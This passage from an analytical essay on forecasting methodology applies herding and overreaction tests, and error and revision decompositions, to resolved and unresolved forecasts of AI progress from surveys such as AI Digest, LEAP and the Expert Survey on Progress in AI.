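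Late updating affects the herding tests in the same way as noise. A forecaster who missed the news is at 35 when the average is 40, then moves to 45 after reading it, which counts as a step toward the consensus in the revision test. The old forecast of 35 was below the consensus and probably too low, which raises S, a sign of anti-herding in the error test. Clements shows that blurred figures also produce herding in the revision test and anti-herding in the error test. Even his more robust version fails here, because a person with old or blurred information could learn something from the consensus.

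More recent evidence also indicates that the consensus adjusts too little. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, found that the mean forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters often misses in the same direction twice in a row. They correct it by adding about half of the last error, so if the mean was 1 point too low last quarter, they raise the new one by half a point. The correction often improved accuracy materially, both before and after 2000 and through the financial crisis and the pandemic. The benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, when the last known error is a year old.

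Individuals appear to have the opposite fault. In 2020, Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on each person's own errors and revisions:

own error = a + b × own latest revision

They found that b was typically negative for individuals, which means that people revise too far, even where the consensus revises too little. This can happen even if the forecasters never speak to each other. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben get separate tips about the roadworks and the football match. If each of them reacts 50% more than they should, Ana adds 9 minutes when her tip justifies 6, so over many days her b is −1/3. The drive reflects both tips in full, but the average forecast includes only half of each person's exaggerated reaction, which is three quarters of what it should be. The b of the consensus is therefore +1/3.

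The *Augmented information rigidity test* and the work of Adam and colleagues on overconfidence support the same conclusion. For currencies, Allayioti and Garratt found little overreaction one month ahead, when the slope pooled across forecasters was significant for only one of nine currencies. It was significant for five at three months, four of them only at the 10 percent level, and for all nine at six months. Eight of the six-month slopes were between −0.86 and −1.10, and the slope for the British pound was −0.16. A slope of −1 means that revising the forecast did not, on average, bring it closer to the outcome.

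Noise can also make b negative without any overreaction to news, because a random upward slip in a forecast raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount. Allayioti and Garratt found about the same overreaction after adding each forecaster's distance from the consensus to the regression, so the two measures don't simply duplicate each other. Neither measure can distinguish a forecaster who overrates good information from one who has none.

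The tests are most informative together, and each of them leaves more than one explanation open.

| Result | What can produce it | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| S below ½ | Herding, too much trust in the consensus, or reluctance to change one's own last forecast | People departed from the consensus less than their information justified. Copying is one possible reason. |
| S near ½ | Honest forecasts, sensible deference, or herding that noise conceals | Nothing about whether people copied |
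| S above ½ | Anti-herding, overconfidence, noise or old information | Departures from the consensus were too large. Mild herding may still be present. |
| Revisions move toward a consensus that people already knew | Growing herding, noise or old information | Some forecasts were needlessly far from the consensus at first |
| Revisions move toward a consensus that came out later | All of the above, and ordinary learning | Very little |
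| Revisions suggest herding and S is above ½ | Most simply, noise or old information | The apparent herding is weak evidence of copying |
| The consensus keeps moving too little | Late updating, blurred figures, or separate tips that the average dilutes | The next consensus error is partly predictable. This doesn't show that anyone copied. |
| Individuals keep moving too far | Overreaction, anti-herding or noise | Their latest revisions deserve less weight than they gave them |

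## Apply the split to AI forecasts whose outcomes are known

Enough AI forecasts have now resolved to fill a table. The research group Epoch AI published the results of the AI Digest survey for 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that have resolved so far. Many of the comparisons for LEAP come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by Todd (2026), who is a LEAP panelist.

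These sources mostly give each panel's consensus, so the errors below are mainly common shock and shared bias. A positive error doesn't always mean that progress was faster than forecast, because a cost that stays above its forecast also gives a positive error, so the last column gives the direction in words.

| Panel | Series and target | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Change was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
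| AI Digest | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | Faster, barely |
| AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | Slower |
| AI Digest | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +20 points | Faster |
| AI Digest | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | Faster |
| AI Digest | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | Faster, barely |
| AI Digest | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn | Faster |
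| AI Digest | Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | −1.4 points | Slower |
| LEAP | Working hours in which people use generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | +1.7 points | Faster |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | 53% or more | +39 points or more | Faster |
| LEAP experts | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% or more | +19 points or more | Faster |
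| LEAP superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July | +$10bn by July | Faster |
| LEAP experts | METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Tournament superforecasters | Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | +$3.00 | Slower |
| Tournament superforecasters | Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32m tonnes | 0.01m tonnes | −0.31m tonnes | Slower |

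RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts' performance. SWE-bench Verified has 500 repairs to real software, Cybench has tasks from professional hacking contests, OSWorld has simple computer tasks, and LiveCodeBench Pro has hard programming problems.

Some of the outcomes are uncertain. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld score as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the panel's error. The RE-Bench score comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and a newer model might have done better. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LiveCodeBench Pro, the hard part of the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. The median forecast of 14 percent was about two problems. The best score reached 33 percent, or five problems, just after the survey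 closed in December 2025. The median expert had forecast that score for the end of 2030.

On the METR question, the median expert's forecast could still prove too high or too low. It was slightly above the May result, but the record can only rise before the end of December. Todd, who forecast 6 hours, thought in October that the record was on track to reach that. If it does, the median expert's error will be about +2.6 hours.

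### Events that came early

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, between June and October 2022 tournament participants also gave probabilities for questions that resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

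| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the three scores and expected the gold medal later than it came, but the experts were less surprised every time. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on hydrogen, at $3.50 per kilogram, and on carbon capture, at 0.60 million tonnes, which made their forecasts on those questions worse. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so a tendency to expect fast change seems to have helped with AI and hurt with climate technology.

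AI progress exceeded the forecasts most in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent and another quarter put it below 30 percent. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2027 was 7 percent.

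OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (2026). LEAP's superforecasters then gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis would come in 2050.

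The researchers' median date was 28 years too late. The superforecasters' 10 percent is harder to judge, because one event isn't enough to show that a 10 percent probability was wrong. AI systems of one generation solved both problems within eleven weeks, so these forecasts all failed because of one surprise. Listing more forecasters who missed it adds no further evidence of a lasting bias.

Todd says his forecast missed because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, an expectation others may have shared. Shared information could also help. The LEAP panelists who relied on Google DeepMind's statement about one of these problems were closer to the truth than those who dismissed it, even though OpenAI solved the problem first.

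Whether a forecast counts as an error depends on the question's wording. A question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer from its 17 forecasters was December 2035 (Metaculus, 2024). A proof by a mathematician working with Claude may not count, and peer review takes time, so an event that fits LEAP's wording could leave the Metaculus question open for years.

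### How much the tally supports

Without the Millennium problems and the unresolved METR question, the two tables contain 15 resolved AI questions. Change was faster than forecast on 13 of them and slower on two. If the questions were unrelated and each direction were equally likely, at least 13 would come out faster about once in 270 tries. This suggests that the panels share a bias toward expecting too little change, but the 1-in-270 figure overstates the evidence.

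One reason is that we can identify forecasts that are too low sooner than forecasts that are too high. For example, LEAP asks for the highest FrontierMath score any model will reach by the end of 2030. If a score passes the forecast before then, we know the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until the date arrives. Three of LEAP's four "faster" rows are early results of this kind. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high, but he won't know until the year is over. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right so far.

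Early results can still be informative when the gap is large. Only about 23 percent of LEAP's experts forecast a FrontierMath score of 90 percent or more by 2030, and the score was 94 percent in September 2026. So more than three quarters of the experts' forecasts are already too low, four years before the target date. This is one of the few things we know about the individual answers, and it shows that the error was not limited to a few people who pulled the median down.

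Some groups expected faster progress than occurred. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 percent. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

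The two forecasts of FrontierMath help separate bias from shock. AI Digest's respondents, who came mainly from its newsletter and social media, were almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was more than most of its panelists expected. So the LEAP panel forecast a lower score than AI Digest's respondents did, for a later date and with several more months of news. The same AI models surprised both panels, so the difference must come from the people or from the information in the two questionnaires.

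Respondents to AI Digest who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. Their accuracy was about the same, because higher forecasts were more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows the same pattern among the project's staff, who tend to expect fast progress. They did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

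There is also evidence of individual error. In the tournament, the median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, and a median can only gain accuracy by cancelling errors that point in different directions. But this result covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Neither individuals nor the median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

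### Errors that came with the questionnaire

AI Digest's revenue question listed the three companies' combined annual revenue rate as $4.7 billion. OpenAI's part of that figure dated from August 2024, and by the end of the year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the figure shown. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which closes about 40 percent of the gap between the median forecast and the actual $30.4 billion.

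The remaining 60 percent is a real underestimate of growth, since revenue grew about 4.8 times. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had confused the yearly rate with the total for 2025, which would also be a questionnaire error. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the yearly rate, two clearly used the full-year total and 22 were vague. Misreading is therefore unlikely to explain much of the underestimate.

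The same correction has a stranger effect on LEAP's question about working hours, where most panelists forecast double the starting figure they were shown. The table also applies this doubling to the range from the later version of the study.

| Question | Starting figure | Forecast at the same multiple | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, as shown | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn |
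| Revenue, corrected | $6.4bn | $21.8bn | $30.4bn | +$8.6bn |
| Working hours, as shown | 2% | 4% | 5.7% | +1.7 points |
| Working hours, low end of the later range | 1.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% | +2.5 points |
| Working hours, midpoint of the later range | 4.1% | 8.2% | 5.7% | −2.5 points |
| Working hours, high end of the later range | 6.6% | 13.2% | 5.7% | −7.5 points |

At the midpoint, the panel would have expected too much, though it had seemed to expect too little. The starting figure is too uncertain to show whether the panel underestimated the growth in AI use at work, so this question should not count as evidence of a shared bias. The correction also assumes that people multiplied the figure they saw. Anyone who knew a better figure, or who added a few points to the one shown, would have needed a different correction, and a researcher would have to read individual explanations to identify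 them.

The survey's starting figure for FrontierMath was too high. After OpenAI announced its o3 model, the survey listed the current best score as 24 percent, a figure from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI, whose measurements decided the outcome, later put o3 at 18.7 percent. Scaling the median forecast down in the same proportion gives 31 percent, almost 10 points below the outcome. The panel's near-perfect forecast may therefore be the result of two errors that cancelled out.

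An outdated starting figure counts as part of the common shock, but if a survey used old figures every year, the error would look like a bias. Comparing forecast growth with actual growth removes much of this error.

### One survey can contain two horizons

The AI Futures Project counts 138 respondents who answered AI Digest's survey before the o3 announcement and 275 who answered afterwards. The best FrontierMath score jumped from 2 to 24 percent between the two groups' responses. According to Epoch AI, the early group's median forecast was about 30 percent too low, and the late group's was about 10 percent too high.

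Pooling the two groups gives the median of 40 percent and an error of less than one point. A researcher who saw only the pooled result would conclude that the forecasters had been right, but the early ones had expected too little and the late ones had overreacted slightly to the news. This is why every forecast should be labelled with its horizon. Here the label should be the date of the answer, since a few weeks made more difference than the number of months left in the year.

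The gap between the two medians only roughly measures how much the news of o3 changed forecasts, because different people answered before and after it, and the early respondents may have differed from the later ones to begin with. For SWE-bench Verified, the survey also didn't update the scores it displayed until several weeks after its release, so some people reasoned from 55 percent when the best score was already about 72. The median was still 7 points too high, even though the outdated score must have lowered it.

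### Many benchmarks, few independent targets

Each new model takes most of the tests, and companies build their models with similar methods, so a surprise on one AI benchmark may come with surprises on others. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with those on the other three benchmarks in the survey, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. The split, however, depends on whether the forecast errors are correlated. If they had the correlation of 0.66 that Mitchell and Pearce found between two interest rates, the average of five benchmark errors would be as variable as the average of only 1.4 independent ones. With a hundred benchmarks, the equivalent number would still be only about 1.5.

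Nobody knows the real correlation, because estimating it requires data on the same series over many years. In 2025, Cybench came out 20 points above its forecast and SWE-bench Verified 7 points below, so a single strong year does not fully explain the errors.

The AI Digest survey does offer one direct sign of shared error. More than a hundred respondents per question gave a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. If the ranges were well calibrated and people's errors were unrelated, the share containing the outcome would nearly always be within 7 points of 80 percent on each question. The share averaged 77 percent across the seven questions, but it was 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified, 70 percent for Cybench and 58 percent for revenue. The misses were concentrated on particular questions, as they would be if each question had its own common shock. Respondents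 may also have been more overconfident on some questions than on others.

Todd's account of his own errors contains both a shock and a bias. The shock came from uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or slow to its earlier rate. His forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress stayed fast, so anyone who hedged this way would have been too low on every benchmark at once. The bias came from how he thought about scores. He writes that he hadn't fully appreciated that, with steady progress, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. That mistake would push down every forecast of a low score, year after year, until the forecaster noticed it. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, so his bias changed over time, whereas the model assumes it is constant.

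If all benchmarks in one period count as a single target, the record contains about three targets, which overlap: the tournament's from 2022 to 2025, AI Digest's for 2025, and LEAP's for 2025 and 2026. Even if the three were independent, all of them would come out faster than forecast by chance one time in eight, far more often than one in 270.

### What a test for copying would need

To detect herding with w = 0.2, the slope test needs individual forecasts, a consensus that was already public, and about 50 independent targets. If benchmarks, revenue, use at work and public opinion give four independent targets a year, which is probably generous, LEAP's planned three years would supply only twelve. With twelve targets, herding of that strength would be only about one standard error away from honest forecasting.

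AI Digest's survey has more than 2,400 answers to its seven numerical questions, and the overshoot test needed only about 250 independent forecasts. But nobody had published a consensus for these targets before the survey, so the only one available is the median of the same round, and the test can't detect herding with that median. On Cybench the median was 62 and the outcome was 82, so 100 percent of the forecasts below the median also undershot the outcome. If 20 percent of the forecasts above the median exceeded 82, S would be ½ × (1 + 0.2), or 0.6.

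If everyone had herded halfway to the median, even a forecast of 100 would have become 81. Nobody would have exceeded the outcome, and S would be exactly ½, the value that normally indicates honest forecasting. The same arithmetic applies whichever side of the median the outcome falls on, so when half of the panel is above the consensus and half below it on each target, S can't drop below ½ whatever the forecasters do.

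LEAP could avoid this problem only by repeating its questions, so that panelists answer after a consensus for the same target is public.

Nobody seems to have published a herding test on expert forecasts of AI progress. The closest study is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which uses Metaculus questions on many subjects to test whether human forecasters copy AI models. Spiro asked three AI models for probabilities on 568 resolved questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. So forecasters who each consulted a different chatbot would pick up much the same mistakes.

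To see whether they did, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For each one, the study compares how far the crowd's forecast moved with how far it would have had to move to reach two points, the eventual outcome and the AI models' answer:

shift = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (AI answer − earlier forecast)

When the outcome was left out of the equation, the crowd seemed to follow the AI models, with a correlation of 0.20 that was unlikely to be due to chance. Including the outcome reduced c to 0.023, with a standard error of 0.025, so the movement toward the AI answers can be explained by people and models both getting closer to the truth. Learning and copying can be confused in the same way in the revision tests.

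The study doesn't rule out copying either. It had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that detecting one reliably would take about 500 questions. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than the models, so it had little reason to copy them, and its published forecast is a median that a few copiers would hardly move. The models Spiro used date from well after early 2023, when the crowd made its second forecast, so they only stand in for the chatbot that people could have consulted then. Even 179 questions from many fields were too few to settle the matter, and forecasts of AI progress offer far fewer independent outcomes.

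## Compare revisions when no outcome is known

Forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly all work have no outcomes yet, so nobody can split their errors. Panelists do revise these forecasts, though, and a revision is the difference between two errors:

(outcome − earlier forecast) − (outcome − later forecast) = later forecast − earlier forecast

A revision is the difference between an expert's earlier and later forecasts of the same event, so a researcher can measure it decades before the target date. The subtraction also removes any constant bias. If every expert on a panel has always put human-level AI twenty years too late, their revisions look the same as those of an unbiased panel. Revisions can therefore show how experts respond to news, but not whether the whole panel was biased from the start.

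### Revisions that nobody can predict

The economist William Nordhaus set out the main test in 1987. If someone can predict a forecaster's next revision from what is already known, the forecaster has ignored some information and should make the change now. Suppose Ana forecasts the length of Friday's drive every evening from Monday to Thursday, and writes 35, 38, 41 and 44 minutes. One such week proves little, because bad news may have arrived every day. But if her forecasts climb or fall in equal steps every week, anyone can guess Thursday's forecast from Monday's and Tuesday's, so Ana should have made that forecast on Tuesday.

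Researchers can check for this by fitting a line to people's successive revisions of the same target:

revision = a + b × previous revision

For efficient forecasters, a and b are both zero, apart from chance. A positive b means that forecasters take in news too slowly, while noise pushes b below zero. If a forecaster's belief never changes but every answer contains a random error, b is −½, because the next answer usually moves back toward the belief. A forecaster who updates slowly and also makes random errors can have a b of zero, so passing the test doesn't prove efficiency. The test needs at least three surveys of the same people about the same target, since two surveys give only one revision.

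Until human-level AI arrives, an efficient panel's forecast dates should drift slowly later unless there is news of faster progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2027 to 2036, so the average of the possible dates is 2031.5. If 2027 passes without it, the average of the remaining dates is 2032. This fits Nordhaus's rule because the 90 percent chance of a half-year delay is exactly balanced by the 10 percent chance that AI arrives in 2027, 4.5 years before the average. A panel that gives the same date year after year has in effect become more optimistic.

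### The same LEAP panelists nine months apart

Revisions, like errors, have a common part, which is the panel's average revision, and an individual part, which is each person's difference from that average. The common part contains the news that reached everybody and any change in a shared bias.

LEAP has one long-range question that allows this comparison. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist spread probabilities over the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

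| Group | Average, mid-2025 | Average, spring 2026 | Common revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so changes in who took part can't explain the shifts in their averages. Individual revisions were much larger than the shift common to each group. The institute reports that 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15 percent rose and 11 percent fell by more than one level. If the individual revisions follow a bell curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. The fit is rough, since the curve would centre on +0.1, below both groups' averages. On that estimate, the common shift makes up about 5 percent of the experts' squared revisions and 16 percent of the superforecasters'.

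Noise alone could produce most of this spread, so we can't conclude from it that the panelists mostly think for themselves. If nobody had changed their mind but each answer was off by about 0.6 levels, a panelist's two answers would typically differ by 0.85 levels. Errors of that size are easy to make when spreading probabilities over descriptions such as "technology of the century" for a year 14 years away.

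The published averages also don't show how the common revision came about. The superforecasters started 0.36 levels below the experts and finished 0.17 below them. They could have read the experts' first answers, which the institute published in November 2025, and moved toward them. They could equally have revised more in response to the same news, because people who expected less from AI had more reason to be surprised by a year in which benchmark scores outran most forecasts. Distinguishing these explanations would require each superforecaster's two answers and, ideally, a record of whether they had read the published results.

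An average also doesn't show which experts changed their forecasts. A rise of 0.20 could mean that everyone moved up by 0.20 or that a fifth of the experts moved up by a full level. According to Murphy and colleagues, experts gave a 32 percent chance in 2025 and a 35 percent chance in spring 2026 that AI would reach level 9 or higher. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose much more, from 38 to 53 percent. Much of the increase therefore probably came from experts who had expected AI to matter less than electricity, while opinion about the most extreme outcomes changed little.

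Nordhaus's test will be possible when the institute asks the question a third time. If the experts who moved up in spring 2026 tend to move up again, they revised too slowly. If they tend to move back down, much of their first revision was noise.

### Thirteen years earlier, from different people

The most quoted change in expert timelines is a difference between two surveys, and no individual researcher made it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI put a 50 percent chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. High-level machine intelligence means that machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than workers can. The corresponding date for machines being able to do every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

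The organisers asked almost the same questions in both years, but the respondents differed. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023, and 15 percent of those invited in 2023 took part. A change in who responds can move the date by itself. Suppose 40 percent of respondents put an 80 percent chance on human-level AI by 2050 and the other 60 percent put a 30 percent chance on it, for an average of 50 percent. If the proportions are reversed the next year, the average rises to 60 percent, and the date by which it reaches 50 percent moves earlier.

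Real groups of researchers do differ in this way. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others, and they were only 84 percent as likely as the average researcher to reply. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Some of the thirteen-year change probably reflects researchers changing their minds, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but the published results can't show how much.

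*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 that contacted some of the researchers who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for a 50 percent chance moved fourteen years later, from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, probably because the group was small. These are the only true revisions in this series of surveys, and they were about as large as the famous shift but went in the opposite direction.

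Question wording moves dates even further. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers. The organisers asked a random half of respondents for the number of years until a 50 percent chance, and the median answer was 20 years, or 2043. They asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the median answer reached 50 percent only at 40 years, or 2063.

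| What differs | 50 percent date | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 samples, all tasks | 2060 and 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 2022 and 2023 samples, all occupations | 2164 and 2116 | 48 years earlier |
| Same researchers in 2016 and 2019 | 2062 and 2076 | 14 years later |
| 2023, asked for a probability or for a year | 2063 and 2043 | 20 years |
| 2023, all occupations or all tasks | 2116 and 2047 | 69 years |

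A constant wording effect cancels when one compares two survey years, so the last two rows can't explain the shift from 2060 to 2047. But they show that respondents hold these dates loosely. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the 69-year gap means at least one of the two questions failed to capture what researchers believe. Adamczewski combined both questions, took medians instead of averaging the probabilities, and got 2073.

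In AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the organisers' headline for the 2024 survey was "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". If the dates moved earlier in both 2023 and 2024, that would be only weak evidence under Nordhaus's rule that the researchers were slow to update, because two moves go in the same direction half the time by chance and each came from a new sample.

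### One estimate that moved a whole team

Forecasters who publish their dates under their own names, with reasons, are easier to follow. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why their dates moved between January and April. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount.

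Kokotajlo and Lifland were both responding to common news, namely METR's updated measurements and results from new models. They had estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. On his own judgment, Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thinks such an AI needs to handle, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

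In November the whole team moved their forecasts earlier at the same time, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, had given only a 50 percent chance that such AI would arrive before 2029.

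The forecasters share almost all of this revision, and it depends heavily on one estimate of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, all of the forecasts are too early for the same reason. The forecasters also work together and use the same model, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from one careful member's forecast. It would still be wrong to call this copying, because the reasons they gave concern METR's evidence, not one another's dates.

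### What the 49 and 51 percent measure

People sometimes take disagreement as a sign that panelists are independent, and LEAP's experts do disagree. Murphy and colleagues asked them for a median and for the 25th and 75th percentiles, then combined the answers into one distribution for each question. Across all such questions, 49 percent of the variation comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 51 percent from differences among the experts' forecasts.

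Two very different panels can have the same split between variance within forecasters and variance between them. Suppose 300 housemates each study the traffic alone, and their forecasts of Friday's drive average 40 minutes with a variance of 100. Each housemate's own uncertainty also has a variance of 100, so half of the total variance is within forecasters and half is between them. Now suppose instead that 150 housemates adopt Ana's forecast of 30 minutes and the other 150 adopt Ben's forecast of 50, with everyone as unsure as before. The variance between them is still 100, so the split is the same, even though the house has only two opinions.

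A shared error doesn't affect the division either. Adding 20 minutes to every forecast in either house changes neither each person's doubt nor the distance between people's forecasts. LEAP's 49 and 51 percent show that the median hides a wide range of views, but they involve no outcomes and no record of who influenced whom, so they can't show how many independent views the panel has.

We can learn more from revisions. If Ana hears about roadworks and raises her forecast by 8 minutes, her 150 followers will do the same, while Ben's group won't change theirs. In the other house, individual revisions have no such pattern. A researcher with individual answers from several survey waves could subtract the revision common to all panelists, then look for panelists whose remaining revisions repeatedly move together. But such a cluster may only mean that some panelists read the same newsletter.

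### When the panel's opinion is the answer

LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) asks what the panel itself will say. The median expert puts an 80 percent chance on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Supposing that they do, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The figure of 2050 sounds more definite than it is, because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees. Counting that chance, the probability reaches 50 percent only around 2057. (This treats the medians as one person's answers, which is only approximately right.)

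A panelist's answer depends on when they expect AGI to exist and how quickly they expect colleagues to recognise it. Two experts can therefore give the same answer even if they expect AGI ten years apart. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the panel will take five years to recognise it should answer 2045. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 and thinks the panel will be convinced five years too soon should also answer 2045.

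Questions like this also make copying and honest forecasting look the same. Suppose Ben expects AGI in 2035 and reads that the panel's median is 2050. The question is about his colleagues' votes, and he has learned that they are more sceptical than he thought, so he should move his answer later. He could reasonably stand by 2035 if the question were about the technology. A test of revisions toward the consensus would count his change as a sign of herding, though he has reported his best estimate and hasn't changed his mind about AI.

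LEAP's scenario question has the same difficulty. The institute no longer presents its 23 percent for "rapid" as a probability, but that correction can't recover what each expert thinks about AI. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an expert sees a 25 percent chance of rapid progress, and expects 90 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the weighted average, 37.5 percent. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20 percent.

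The scenarios themselves were also in dispute. The "slow" one includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought so much progress by 2030 was very unlikely and feared that calling it slow would push answers upward. A member of the institute's team replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that panelists only had to pick the best match. The institute asked about votes so that it could score the answers later. That is a good reason to ask, but revisions to the answers will always reflect both news about AI and news about the panel.

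### Thirty years of ten-year forecasts

Economists have faced a similar problem with productivity, which is output per hour of work. In the first quarter of each year, the Philadelphia Fed asks its panel how fast US productivity will grow over the next ten years. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compares the median forecasts with actual growth.

| Forecasts made in | Median forecast, per year | Growth over the following decade | Error |
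|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | 1.5% | 2.1 to 2.7% | +0.6 to +1.2 points |
| 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 points |
| 2023 | 1.3% | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | Not yet known | Not yet known |

From 1992 to 1998 the median did not change, while computers and the internet spread through the economy. A forecast that never changes passes Nordhaus's test, because when every revision is zero, the last revision can't help predict the next one. The test therefore would not have detected that the panel was missing a boom in those years.

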